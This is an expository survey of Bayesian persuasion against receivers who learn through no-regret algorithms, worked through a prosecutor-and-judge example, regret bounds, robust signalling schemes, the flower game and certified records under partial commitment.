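# Persuading receivers who learn from repeated interaction

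## Persuasion, learning and regret

Bayesian persuasion is a model from economics in which a sender influences what a receiver does only by choosing how its signals to the receiver depend on the facts. The sender cannot pay the receiver or change the receiver's preferences. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, gave the model its standard form, with advertising, courts, lobbying, financial disclosure and political campaigns in mind.

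The state of the world consists of the facts that matter to both parties, and the prior is the probability of each state before anyone sends a signal. The sender first picks a signalling scheme, a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state. It binds itself to this scheme before it sees the state, an ability economists call commitment. It then observes the state and sends a signal as the scheme prescribes. A Bayesian receiver, who knows the prior and the scheme, uses Bayes' rule to work out the posterior, which is the probability of each state given the signal, and takes the action that is best for it given those probabilities. The persuasion value, written U*, is the most a sender can gain per round, on average, against such a receiver.

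A receiver who has never seen the scheme, and may not know the prior, cannot do this calculation. It can still act on what happened the last hundred times it heard a given signal. Whether the sender then earns less than, about or more than U* depends on how the receiver learns.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example shows how persuasion works when the receiver is fully rational. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and he earns 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

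With no evidence, the judge acquits every defendant, because each is more likely innocent than guilty, and the prosecutor's payoff is zero. If the prosecutor always reveals the truth, the judge convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with a less informative scheme, in which he says "guilty" for every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones, and "innocent" for the rest.

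Out of 100 defendants, then, 30 are guilty and the prosecutor calls all of them guilty. He says the same of 30 of the 70 innocents. When the judge hears "guilty", Bayes' rule gives her

Pr(guilty | "guilty") = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

At even odds, the judge does equally well by convicting or acquitting. The model assumes that she breaks ties in the sender's favor, so she convicts. A prosecutor can avoid relying on this assumption by saying "guilty" of slightly fewer innocent defendants, which slightly lowers the conviction rate. The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent, so U* = 0.6.

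No scheme does better. The judge convicts only if at least half of the people the prosecutor calls guilty really are, so with 30 guilty defendants in every 100, the prosecutor can get at most 60 convicted. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, the only constraint Bayes' rule puts on the sender is that the posteriors, weighted by how often each arises, must average to the prior. Here the judge's posterior is 0 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in the other 60%, so the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the prior.

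The judge gets 70 verdicts in 100 right, 40 of them acquittals and 30 convictions. She would have got the same number right by acquitting everybody without listening, because the prosecutor has designed the evidence so that all the benefit goes to him.

Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, note that this works only if the judge has an accurate prior, knows the prosecutor's scheme, updates by Bayes' rule, and knows her own payoffs exactly. They add that people often fail to update as Bayes' rule prescribes, and small errors can matter here. Suppose the judge thinks that only 20% of defendants are guilty. When she hears "guilty", her belief that the defendant is guilty rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 3/7), or about 0.37. She acquits, so the prosecutor's scheme wins no convictions. A judge who knows the prior but wrongly believes the prosecutor is honest convicts whenever she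 hears "guilty", so he could get all 100 defendants convicted by saying it of each.

The prosecutor also needs commitment, which the law provides in the courtroom example. He chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must then report the full outcome, good or bad. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention other settings where assuming commitment is reasonable, such as a school that adopts a coarse grading policy or a drug company that must register a trial's design before enrolling anyone.

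Without commitment the model becomes cheap talk, in which the sender sees the state first and then says whatever suits it, without penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed this case. In the courtroom, cheap talk gets the prosecutor no convictions. If some phrase led to more convictions than the others, he would use it for every defendant, guilty or not, so it would carry no information, and the judge would rely on her 30% prior and acquit. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, explains that commitment helps in general because the sender no longer has to want to send each signal when the time comes. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication with a Bayesian receiver gives the sender more than commitment does, so U* is an upper bound as well as a benchmark.

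### The repeated game

In a larger literature, the sender learns and the receiver has a fixed way of turning signals into beliefs, usually Bayes' rule. For example, Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, study a sender who does not know what other evidence the receiver has. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, study a sender who does not know how far the receiver discounts its signals. *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) studies a sender who does not know which type of receiver it faces. Chen and Lin reversed the roles, so that the receiver has to learn what the signals are worth, while the sender may know everything from the start.

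Lin and Chen (2024) set out the full game in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*. The two parties play for T rounds, and each round runs as follows.

1. The receiver consults its record of past rounds and fixes a response to every signal it might hear. The response can be random: on "guilty", for example, convict with probability 0.8.
2. The sender chooses a signalling scheme for this round.
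3. Chance draws the state from the prior. The sender sees it and the receiver does not.
4. The sender sends a signal, following the scheme it has just chosen.
5. The receiver takes an action, following the response it fixed in step 1.
6. Both collect their payoffs, and the receiver gets some feedback.

In the standard model, the sender commits to a scheme and the receiver responds to it. Here the receiver moves first and the sender commits to nothing, so the prosecutor may use one scheme on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday, without notice. The receiver therefore picks its response without seeing the scheme, which, as Lin and Chen point out, removes the difference between persuasion and cheap talk.

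The sender can benefit from moving second. To find the most it could gain, Lin and Chen assume that it knows the receiver's learning rule and sees the response from step 1 before choosing a scheme. Suppose that today the judge will convict with probability 0.8 on hearing "guilty" and 0.1 on hearing "innocent". The prosecutor's best move today is to call everyone guilty. But the judge keeps a record, and after enough such days she sees that about 70% of the people he called guilty were innocent and stops convicting on his word. He may lose in later rounds what he gains in one, and most of the theory is about the net effect for different kinds of learner.

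The receiver does not need to know the prior, provided that its learning rule makes no use of it. The game does still have a prior, the same one in every round, and this is what makes U* a meaningful yardstick. (Where the states follow no fixed prior, theorists rely on calibration instead, meaning forecasts that agree with observed frequencies.)

Feedback comes in two main kinds. With full feedback, the receiver finds out after each round what every action would have earned. With bandit feedback, it finds out only what its own action earned. The difference hardly matters for the judge, because if she learns that a conviction was wrong, she knows that acquittal would have been right. It matters more for an investor choosing among twenty funds, who can infer little about the other nineteen from the return on one. Lin and Chen allow either kind and assume only that the feedback is good enough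 for the receiver to keep its regret low.

### Regret and swap regret

Regret is how much more the receiver would have earned with the best fixed response to each signal. Write v for the receiver's payoff, and ωₜ, sₜ and aₜ for the state, the signal and the action in round t. Let d be a plan that assigns one action to each signal. Then

Regret = max over plans d of E Σₜ [ v(ωₜ, d(sₜ)) − v(ωₜ, aₜ) ],

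where E stands for the average over chance and the sum runs over all T rounds. A receiver has "no regret" if this total, divided by T, goes to zero as T grows, whatever the sender does. Some regret always remains in the early rounds, when the receiver knows little. The comparison also takes the states and signals as they actually came. It ignores the possibility that the sender would have behaved differently towards a receiver who followed plan d.

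Lin and Chen regard no regret as a mild requirement that many simple learning rules satisfy. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites a field study of advertisers bidding on Bing, whose behaviour was largely consistent with no-regret learning.

Swap regret is a stricter measure. The plan d may now depend on the action the receiver took as well as on the signal:

Swap regret = max over plans d of E Σₜ [ v(ωₜ, d(sₜ, aₜ)) − v(ωₜ, aₜ) ].

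To calculate its swap regret, the receiver takes all the rounds in which it heard a given signal and took a given action, and finds the best single substitute for that action in those rounds. Blum and Mansour's stock-market version is "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". The substitute may still depend only on the signal and not on the action the receiver took, so swap regret is never smaller than regret, and a receiver with no swap regret has no regret either.

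With only two actions, swap regret adds almost nothing to ordinary regret. Replacing every conviction with an acquittal gives the same result as always acquitting, which ordinary regret already covers. The formulas in *On Local Regret* (2012) confirm that, with two actions, zero regret implies zero swap regret.

In a modified example, the judge has a third option, to adjourn, which earns her 0 in every case. The other payoffs also change, so that a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. Convicting earns her 1 if the defendant is guilty and −3 if innocent, while acquitting earns her −1 if the defendant is guilty and 1 if innocent. She hears "guilty" in six rounds, and the prosecutor is telling the truth only in the first three.

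| Round | Defendant | Judge's action | Her payoff | Running total: convict | Running total: acquit | Running total: adjourn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | guilty | convict | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | guilty | convict | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | guilty | convict | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | innocent | convict | −3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | innocent | adjourn | 0 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | innocent | adjourn | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

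The running totals show what each action would have earned if the judge had taken it every time. The highest final total is 0. The judge also earned 0, so her regret is zero. But the defendant was innocent both times she adjourned, and acquitting would have earned her 1 each time. Replacing "convict" with another action would not have increased her payoff over the first four rounds, so her swap regret is 2.

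Playing more rounds does not solve this problem. If the prosecutor is truthful for 3,000 rounds and then false for 3,000, and the judge behaves as before, she convicts for 4,000 rounds and adjourns for 2,000. Her regret is still zero, but her swap regret is 2,000, or a third of a point per round.

She has not been careless, either. In every round she took the action with the highest running total, with ties going to "convict" at the start and to "adjourn" in round 5. She goes wrong because she judges acquittal on the whole record, including three early rounds when the signal meant something else. In the review *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) offers an intuition that applies here. A learner who changes its action has responded to something, and the change marks off the rounds in which things were different. To have no swap regret, the learner must make full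 use of the information in its own changes of action.

Hartline's example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a player wins with scissors against paper half the time and loses with paper against scissors the other half. Her average payoff is zero, and no fixed move would have done better, but she should have played rock whenever she played paper.

Receivers can achieve no swap regret. *From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) gives a general method for converting a no-regret rule into one with no swap regret.

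### Multiplicative weights and mean-based learners

The judge in the table always picks the leader in the running totals. Hartline shows that this rule, like any other rule without randomness, can do very badly against an opponent who controls the payoffs. The opponent can predict the learner's action, then set that action's payoff to 0 and every other action's payoff to 1. The learner earns nothing, while at least one fixed action would have earned 1 in half the rounds or more. A receiver who wants a guarantee against every opponent therefore has to randomise.

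Multiplicative weights is a standard way of doing so. The receiver gives each action a weight that grows with the payoff the action would have earned so far, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. Facing several signals, it keeps a separate set of weights for each. If Uₐ is the total that action a would have earned in past rounds with the current signal, and h is the largest possible payoff in a round, then

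Pr(a) = (1 + ε)^(Uₐ/h) / Σ_b (1 + ε)^(U_b/h),

where the sum runs over all the actions b, and ε, the learning rate, sets how fast the weights respond.

The judge in the earlier example chooses between two verdicts and earns 1 for a correct one and 0 otherwise. With ε = 1, a verdict's weight doubles each time it would have been right. If she has heard "guilty" five times and three of those defendants were guilty, "convict" has a weight of 2³ = 8 and "acquit" has a weight of 2² = 4. The next time she hears "guilty", she convicts with probability 2/3.

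A learning rate that high makes her overreact to recent rounds, but she adapts slowly if the rate is very low. Hartline balances the two by setting the learning rate to ε = √(ln k / n) for k actions and n rounds, which keeps average regret per round to at most 2h√(ln k / n). With two verdicts and h = 1, this bound is about 0.17 over 100 rounds and 0.017 over 10,000.

The rule needs full feedback because it updates the weight of every action. EXP3, a variant for bandit feedback, uses estimated payoffs instead. The receiver divides the payoff of the action it chose by the probability of choosing it, and sets the estimate for every other action to zero. An action it rarely chooses therefore gets a large estimate when it is chosen, which offsets the zeros and makes the estimates right on average. The receiver must also occasionally choose an action at random, so that no probability becomes too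 small to divide by.

If one verdict has been correct more often than the other, a lead of a few per cent of the total number of rounds almost determines the judge's choice, no matter when that lead built up. Over 10,000 rounds with the same signal, the recommended learning rate is about 0.008. At that rate, she convicts about 70% of the time if "convict" is 100 correct verdicts ahead of "acquit", and about 98% of the time if it is 500 ahead.

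Braverman and colleagues call a learner with this feature mean-based. Formally, whenever one action's total past payoff trails another's by more than γT, the learner picks the trailing action with probability at most γ, where T is the number of rounds and γ is a small number that shrinks towards zero as T grows. Lin and Chen apply the definition separately to each signal, counting only the past rounds in which the receiver heard that signal. Mean-based learners include multiplicative weights, common versions of EXP3, and a rule that gives each action a random head start and then picks the one with the highest running total.

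Being mean-based and having no regret are separate properties. The judge in the table, who follows the running totals without randomness, is mean-based but is not guaranteed low regret in general.

A mean-based learner gives old rounds the same weight as new ones, so it is slow to notice when a signal changes meaning. Suppose "guilty" is true 4,000 times in a row and then false every time. A judge who uses multiplicative weights over 10,000 rounds keeps convicting almost every time for about 3,500 more rounds, until the lead of true signals over false ones has shrunk from 4,000 to 500. With two verdicts, the prosecutor gains nothing in the long run from her slowness, because about half the people she convicts are still guilty, as they would be under his best fixed scheme. When the receiver has three or more actions, a sender can sometimes use the delay to earn well above U*.

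## What a sender can secure with one fixed signalling scheme

A sender who faces a learning receiver can simply choose one signalling scheme and use it in every round. Lin and Chen prove that this is enough to earn almost the persuasion value. If the receiver's regret per round is at most δ, some fixed scheme earns the sender at least

U* − C√δ

per round, where C depends on the payoffs and the prior but not on the number of rounds. For a no-regret receiver, δ goes to zero as the game gets longer, so the sender's average payoff approaches U*. To find the scheme, the sender needs to know the prior, both parties' payoffs and the bound δ. It does not need to know which learning rule the receiver follows.

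Lin and Chen first replace the T-round game with a single round in which the receiver responds almost optimally. They then look for a scheme that works well for the sender against every such response.

### From learning to approximate best response

A response is an approximate best response if its expected payoff is within δ of the best. If the sender never changes its scheme, a no-regret receiver's behaviour meets this definition on average, though it may be far from a best response in any one round.

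1. For each signal, average the receiver's behaviour over all T rounds. If the judge always acquits on "guilty" in the first 1,000 rounds and always convicts in the next 9,000, her average response to "guilty" is to convict with probability 0.9.
2. Because the scheme and the prior stay the same, each signal leads to the same posterior in every round. A wrong response to "guilty" therefore costs the judge as much, in expectation, in round 5,000 as in round 5. It follows that both parties earn, per round, exactly what they would earn in a single round in which the judge used her average response.
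3. For the same reason, a plan that assigns one action to each signal has the same expected payoff in every round. The best such plan is what a Bayesian receiver would do.
4. The receiver's regret per round is the payoff of the best plan minus the payoff of the average response. By assumption this is at most δ, so the average response is an approximate best response.

In symbols, let V(π, ρ) be the receiver's expected payoff in one round when the sender uses scheme π and the receiver uses response ρ. If ρ̄ is the average response, then

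Regret / T = max over plans d of V(π, d) − V(π, ρ̄) ≤ δ.

The sender can now ignore the order of events. It needs the scheme that gives it the highest payoff when the receiver picks, from all the responses within δ of its own best, the one that is worst for the sender. Step 2 relies on the scheme being fixed, because if "guilty" meant one thing in the early rounds and another in the late ones, the payoffs would depend on when the judge convicted as well as how often.

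The same analysis covers receivers who err for reasons other than learning. Lin and Chen give two examples, both with receiver payoffs between 0 and 1. In the first, the receiver's posterior gets no event's probability wrong by more than ε, and the receiver always takes an action whose expected payoff is within 2ε of the best. The second is quantal response, a standard model of noisy choice in which the receiver picks each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), so a higher λ makes the best action more likely. Lin and Chen show that this receiver's average loss is at most (1 + ln(|A|λ))/λ, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions and λ = 1,000, the bound is about 0.009.

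### Moving posteriors away from indifference

The scheme that is best against a Bayesian receiver is a poor choice here because it leaves the judge indifferent when she hears "guilty". She can then acquit everybody without regret, and the prosecutor gets nothing. To avoid this risk, he has to make her strictly prefer convicting when she hears "guilty".

Chen and Lin call the remedy robustification. The prosecutor says "guilty" of somewhat fewer innocent defendants, so that conviction becomes the better verdict by a clear margin. The right margin depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes.

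The easier case is a judge who never randomises and whose response to each signal earns within δ of the best possible payoff. If the posterior probability of guilt after "guilty" is μ, convicting earns her μ and acquitting earns her 1 − μ, so she has to convict once the difference, 2μ − 1, exceeds δ. With δ = 0.01, a posterior just above 0.505 is enough. Since 30% of defendants are guilty, the prosecutor can say "guilty" in 0.3/0.505, or 59.4%, of cases. His payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.594.

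Lin and Chen's construction works for any number of states and actions. They start with a scheme that earns U* against a Bayesian receiver, and note which action each signal leads to. They assume that, for some G > 0, every action beats all the others by at least G at some belief. For the judge, G is 1, because conviction is better by 1 when she is certain of guilt, as is acquittal when she is certain of innocence. They then shift each posterior just over δ/G of the way towards the belief that favours the action its signal leads to. After the shift, that action beats every alternative by more than δ.

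The posteriors of any signalling scheme must average to the prior, but the shifted posteriors may not. Lin and Chen correct this by adding a signal that the sender uses rarely and whose posterior brings the average back to the prior. In the courtroom example, "guilty" is now stronger evidence of guilt, so the prosecutor restores the average by saying "innocent" more often.

The sender loses a little from the shift in the posteriors and a little more from the extra signal. The total loss is at most 2B(1 + 2/p₀)δ/G, where B is the largest payoff the sender can gain or lose and p₀ is the prior probability of the rarest state. The bound is larger when a state is very rare, because the sender may then need the extra signal more often to bring the average posterior back to the prior.

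### Why the loss is a square root

For a learning receiver, δ limits only the average loss over all rounds and signals. The judge can make larger mistakes if they are rare, so a margin of just over 0.01 no longer guarantees that she will convict.

Let m be the share of all cases in which the prosecutor says "guilty" of a guilty defendant, minus the share in which he says it of an innocent one. If he says it of every guilty defendant and a fraction q of the innocent ones, then m = 0.3 − 0.7q, and he says "guilty" in 0.3 + 0.7q = 0.6 − m of all cases. The judge gains m per round by always convicting on "guilty" instead of always acquitting. If she acquits on "guilty" with probability x, she loses xm per round, so a judge with regret δ can acquit with probability up to δ/m. The prosecutor's payoff against the worst such judge is

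(0.6 − m)(1 − δ/m) = 0.6 + δ − m − 0.6δ/m.

A larger m means fewer "guilty" signals, but the judge can ignore fewer of them. The best compromise is m = √(0.6δ), which gives the prosecutor 0.6 + δ − 2√(0.6δ).

| Judge's regret per round (δ) | Best m | Innocent defendants he calls "guilty" | Worst judge's acquittal rate on "guilty" | Prosecutor's payoff | Lin and Chen's general guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
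| 0.01 | 0.077 | 32% | 12.9% | 0.455 | −0.51 |
| 0.001 | 0.024 | 39% | 4.1% | 0.552 | 0.25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0077 | 42% | 1.3% | 0.585 | 0.49 |

At δ = 0.01 the prosecutor loses about 0.145, almost a quarter of his payoff, compared with 0.006 against the judge who errs by at most 0.01 on each signal.

The last column comes from Lin and Chen's general bound for persuasion problems, U* − 4B√((1 + 2/p₀)δ/G), with B = 1, p₀ = 0.3 and G = 1. At δ = 0.01 it guarantees the prosecutor only −0.51, which is useless because he can never earn less than 0. The bound becomes positive only when δ is below about 0.003. The general theorem shows how the loss shrinks as δ does, but getting a useful number for a particular problem requires working out that problem directly.

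The square root arises in other problems in the same way. If the receiver's average loss is at most δ, it can make mistakes that reduce its payoff by more than Δ in at most a fraction δ/Δ of rounds. A sender who builds in a margin of Δ gives up an amount proportional to Δ and loses a further amount proportional to δ/Δ to the remaining mistakes. The sender's total loss is smallest when Δ is proportional to √δ, which makes the total proportional to √δ too. As Lin and Chen summarise it, the receiver can, with probability √δ, take actions that are √δ worse than the best one.

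The guarantee improves slowly with time because the bound on the sender's loss is proportional to the square root of the receiver's regret per round. Under standard no-regret rules, that regret falls in proportion to 1/√T, so the bound falls in proportion to T^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If a judge uses multiplicative weights, she must hear a signal about 28,000 times before the regret bound in the previous section guarantees regret of at most 0.01 per round on it.

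### Whether the sender could secure more

No other fixed scheme would do better for the prosecutor. Lin and Chen analyse his problem under different labels and allow schemes with any number of signals. Against each scheme, the receiver who is worst for the sender makes mistakes on the signals that barely favour the sender's preferred action, where mistakes reduce the receiver's own payoff least. The sender then earns at most U* − 2√(2μ₀δ) + δ, where μ₀ is the prior probability of the good state. With μ₀ = 0.3, this bound matches the prosecutor's payoff above.

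Varying the scheme does not help the sender secure more either. For any sender strategy, including one that reacts to the receiver's past actions, Lin and Chen construct a no-regret receiver that holds the sender to the worst-case payoff for δ/2. As long as the sender keeps to the strategy, this receiver chooses the response that is worst for the sender among those that lose the receiver at most δ/2 per round. If the sender departs from the strategy, the receiver switches to an ordinary no-regret rule, which adds at most another δ/2. Its total regret stays within δ per round in both cases. When δ = 0.01, the prosecutor can secure 0.455, and no strategy can guarantee him more than about 0.495.

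The same construction works for receivers with no swap regret. They can still reduce the sender's payoff by an amount of order √δ, although the sender's largest possible gain above U* is proportional to δ, as a later section explains.

A judge like this would have to know the prosecutor's strategy in advance and use all her room for error against him. A sender who knows only δ about the receiver cannot rule out such a judge, but real judges are unlikely to behave this way. A judge who learns from a fixed scheme in the ordinary way makes most of her mistakes early, and her regret per round may soon fall well below the upper bound that her learning rule guarantees.

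### When one action is never strictly better

The square-root bound fails if one of the receiver's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that some other action, or a random mixture of other actions, is at least as good for the receiver in every state. Chen and Lin's example has two equally likely states, A and B. The sender earns 1 if the receiver takes action 1 in state A, and nothing otherwise. The receiver earns 1 if it takes action 2 in state B, and nothing otherwise.

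If the sender reveals the state, a Bayesian receiver is indifferent in state A and breaks the tie in the sender's favour by taking action 1, so U* = 1/2. But action 2 is never worse for the receiver than action 1, so a receiver who always takes action 2 has no regret, whatever the sender does, and the sender earns 0. The sender cannot make its scheme robust to this, because the receiver does not strictly prefer action 1 at any belief.

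If the receiver slightly prefers action 1 in state A, the result holds again, but only for small δ. Suppose action 1 earns the receiver 0.1 in state A, and the sender always reveals the state. Since state A comes up half the time, a receiver who took action 2 in every round would lose 0.05 per round. With δ = 0.01, the receiver can take action 2 in a fifth of the state-A rounds, and the sender earns 0.4. If action 1 earned the receiver only 0.02 in state A, the receiver could take action 2 every time without exceeding δ, and the sender would again earn 0. In Lin and Chen's bound, this sensitivity appears as the division by G.

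### Reaching the persuasion value without commitment

The sender in these results never commits to a signalling scheme. In one-shot cheap talk, a prosecutor who hasn't committed gets no convictions, because the judge cannot react to the scheme he actually uses. In the repeated game she does react to it, with a delay, through her record of past cases. If he consistently says "guilty" of about a third of the innocent defendants, she learns that convicting is the better choice when he says "guilty". His conviction rate then gets close to 0.6, because he behaves as if he had committed to the scheme.

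This substitute for commitment needs many rounds for the average payoff to come close to U*. It also needs a patient sender. Lin and Chen count all rounds equally, but a prosecutor who leaves office next month would do better to call everyone guilty until then. The judge must also find out often enough whether her verdicts were right. If she never learns which of the people she convicted were innocent, her record cannot deter him from calling too many people guilty. The theorem covers only what a sender can secure with a fixed scheme, and leaves open whether he could earn more by changing it.

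### A receiver who counts

Lin and Chen's guarantee covers every no-regret receiver, including perverse ones. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender who uses the same scheme throughout and a receiver who learns in one natural way. The receiver counts how often each state has followed each signal, treats the proportions as its posterior, and takes the best action given that posterior. It then sees the true state and updates the count.

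This receiver behaves like the judge in the previous section's table, who followed the running totals. With a fixed scheme, her estimates become more and more accurate.

Even so, the standard optimal scheme does badly against her. Under that scheme, exactly half of the people the prosecutor calls guilty are guilty. In a finite sample, the proportion she has counted will be slightly above or below one half, and she acquits whenever it is below. Over a long game, she acquits on average in nearly half of the rounds in which the prosecutor says "guilty", and the prosecutor earns about 0.3 per round instead of 0.6. More data does not help, because the true posterior lies exactly at her threshold between acquitting and convicting.

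Probine and colleagues bound what the sender loses in round k, compared with facing a receiver who knows the scheme. When the sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1,

loss in round k ≤ Σₛ √(p(s)/k) × ν(s)/d(s),

where the sum runs over the signals. Here p(s) is the probability that the sender uses signal s, and d(s) is the distance from the posterior after s to the nearest belief at which the receiver would be indifferent between its best action and another. The term ν(s), which they call stochasticity, measures how uncertain the state remains after the signal. It is the square root of the sum of y(1 − y) over the states, where y is each state's posterior probability, and it is zero if the signal reveals the state.

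The sender loses only if the receiver's estimate is far enough off to change its action, which requires an error of at least d(s). By Markov's inequality, the probability of such an error is at most the average error divided by d(s). After h observations of signal s, the average error is at most ν(s)/√h. By round k the receiver has seen the signal about k × p(s) times, so the probability of a wrong action is at most about ν(s)/(d(s)√(k p(s))). The mistake matters only when the signal comes up, so multiplying by p(s) gives the term in the sum.

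In the courtroom, only the "guilty" signal contributes to the bound on the loss, since "innocent" reveals the truth. If the prosecutor uses the scheme from the first row of the table above, which raises the posterior after "guilty" to 0.574, the bound is 4.8/√k, or about 0.15 in round 1,000. The true loss is far smaller, because by then the judge has heard "guilty" about 520 times and the standard error of her estimate is about 0.022. The posterior is more than three standard errors above one half, so she acquits after "guilty" less than once in a thousand times.

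That margin guarded against the worst no-regret judge. Against a judge who counts, the prosecutor could settle for a posterior of 0.55 by round 1,000. He would say "guilty" in 54.5% of cases, she would acquit in about 1% of those, and he would earn about 0.54.

The bound also implies that a scheme with more signals takes longer to learn, because each signal is sent in a smaller share of the rounds. If all signals are equally likely and equally hard to learn, the bound grows with the square root of the number of signals. Probine and colleagues point out that the sender would often like to hide information, but a scheme that reveals more, with fewer signals, is easier to learn.

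### The flower game

Probine and colleagues construct a family of problems, the flower game, to find out how much data a receiver may need. In the version with four equally likely states, the receiver can make a plain bet on one state, which pays 1 if it is right, or a double bet on one state and against another. For example, a double bet on state 1 and against state 3 pays the same as a plain bet on state 1, plus 1/6 in every case, minus 1 if the state is 3. The receiver therefore prefers this double bet to the plain one whenever it puts the probability of state 3 below 1/6. The sender earns 1 if the receiver makes a plain bet on the true state, and nothing from double bets.

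The sender wants the receiver to guess the state correctly, but it cannot reveal too much, because the receiver switches to a double bet if any state's probability falls below 1/6. The best scheme has four signals. After signal 1, state 1 has probability 1/2 and each of the other states has probability exactly 1/6. Signals 2, 3 and 4 do the same for states 2, 3 and 4. A receiver who knows the scheme makes the plain bet and is right half the time, so U* = 1/2.

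A receiver who counts makes the plain bet only if each of the three less likely states has come up in at least a sixth of its observations. With a large sample, the chance of this is about 8% under a normal approximation, so the sender earns about 0.04 instead of 0.5. The sender loses more than 90% of the payoff, compared with half for the prosecutor, because each signal here is on three boundaries and the prosecutor's was exactly on one.

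For the game with n states, Probine and colleagues set the threshold at 1/(2(n − 1)), which keeps U* at 1/2. They consider schemes that would earn within ε of U* if the receiver knew them, and ask how many rounds it takes before such a scheme earns within ε of U* from a receiver who counts. For small ε, the number must be at least of order

n / (ε²(ε + 1/n)).

The factor ε² appears because a nearly optimal scheme must have posteriors close to the boundaries, and the receiver needs a large sample to tell which side of a boundary a posterior is on. The factor (ε + 1/n) reflects how rarely each signal comes up, since in a nearly optimal scheme no signal that leads to a plain bet has a probability above 2(ε + 1/n). The n in the numerator comes from the threshold, which shrinks as the number of states grows, so the receiver has to judge whether rare events are slightly too rare. To get within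 1/n of U*, the sender needs a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as n⁴.

A leader-follower game, known as a Stackelberg game, provides a comparison because it has commitment but no signals. The leader commits to a probability for each of its n actions, and the follower learns those probabilities by watching. With the same payoffs as in the flower game, the leader's best strategy matches one of the sender's posteriors, with 1/2 on one action and the rest spread evenly. The leader can get within 1/n of its full value in a number of rounds of order n³ log n. Doubling n multiplies the number of rounds by about 8 or a little more in the leader's game, and by at least 16 in the sender's.

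The difference arises because the leader can choose one distribution and play it every round, which gives the follower another observation of it each time. The sender cannot choose how often each state occurs. Its posteriors must average to a prior in which all n states are equally likely, and to do well it must spread its signals over all of these states. Each signal then appears in only about one round in n, and the receiver has to learn about each signal separately.

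### Schemes that are easy to learn

Probine and colleagues also look for schemes that do well against a receiver with a limited number of observations. One of their methods uses stochastic gradient descent, simulating the receiver's counts many times and adjusting the scheme step by step to raise the sender's average payoff. The other avoids simulation by assuming that the receiver knows the scheme but follows quantal response, choosing more randomly the closer it is to indifference. Designing for such a receiver pushes the posteriors away from the boundaries, and the parameter λ controls how strongly.

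In a flower game with four states, gradient descent and the quantal-response method both earned the sender more than the standard optimal scheme, which did badly at every stage. Gradient descent worked best up to about 300 rounds. Its schemes used fewer signals, so the receiver could learn them quickly, but this somewhat reduced the sender's long-run payoff. Beyond 300 rounds, the quantal-response method did well. A lower λ helped early on but hurt later, and values below about 30 distorted the problem too much to be useful.

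The quantal-response method was also tried on 100 random problems, each with four states and four actions, and the results showed the same trade-off between early and late payoffs. The averages cover only the 60 or so problems in which the optimisation converged for every λ tried, so they may not be typical. Gradient descent was not run on these problems because of the computing time.

In their last example, a city planner sends safety alerts about 20 equally likely incidents, each affecting 10 of the city's 40 locations. The planner sees which incident has happened and wants people to go as far from it as possible. People also want to avoid the affected area, but otherwise they want to be near the centre. Under a scheme designed for people with about 100 days of experience, nearly all of the planner's payoff came from two signals, compared with four under the standard optimal scheme. The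 gap between the best and second-best places to go after an alert was also larger. The people are simulated, and each day they see where the incident was, whether or not they went near it.

### Certified records and partial commitment

In all the cases so far, the receiver learns by acting and is sometimes harmed by its mistakes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, consider a receiver who can study a record before it acts. A trusted third party publishes past recommendations, each with the true state. The sender cannot choose or alter these records. The receiver then gets one new recommendation and decides whether to follow it.

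The sender's commitment is only partial. With probability ρ, a fixed policy produces the recommendation, and otherwise the sender recommends whatever suits it best. The receiver cannot tell which has happened. In the courtroom example, Zhang and Li's condition for what such a sender can achieve means that the prosecutor gets no convictions unless ρ is at least 4/7. He calls everyone guilty when he is free to choose, so at least a fraction 1 − ρ of innocent defendants are called guilty, and the judge convicts only if that fraction is no more than 3/7. Above the 4/7 threshold, he can still earn the full 0.6 if the fixed policy calls few enough innocent defendants guilty to offset what he does when free. With ρ = 0.8, the policy has to call only 2/7 of them guilty. A prosecutor who faced a learning judge over many rounds needed no commitment, because what he did in one round affected how she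 responded later. Here there is only one decision, and nothing he does when making it can affect the record.

The receiver starts with a finite list of senders it might be facing and uses the record to update the probability of each. A public test then checks whether it is in the receiver's interest, under these probabilities, to follow every possible recommendation. If so, the channel opens, and Zhang and Li prove that following the recommendations is an exact equilibrium. If not, the channel stays closed and the receiver acts on the prior alone.

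How much data the test needs depends on the margin by which following a recommendation beats the alternatives, the same margin that protected the prosecutor above. Zhang and Li's illustration has two states and two possible senders. The real sender recommends the right action 85% of the time, a margin of 0.7, and the other does so 35% of the time. By their formula, 36 records are enough for the test to succeed with probability at least 95%. A receiver who had no list of possible senders and simply counted would need about 330 records for the same assurance. That number grows with the inverse square of the margin, so it would be about 49 times as large at a margin of 0.1, which is what the prosecutor offers with a posterior of 0.55.

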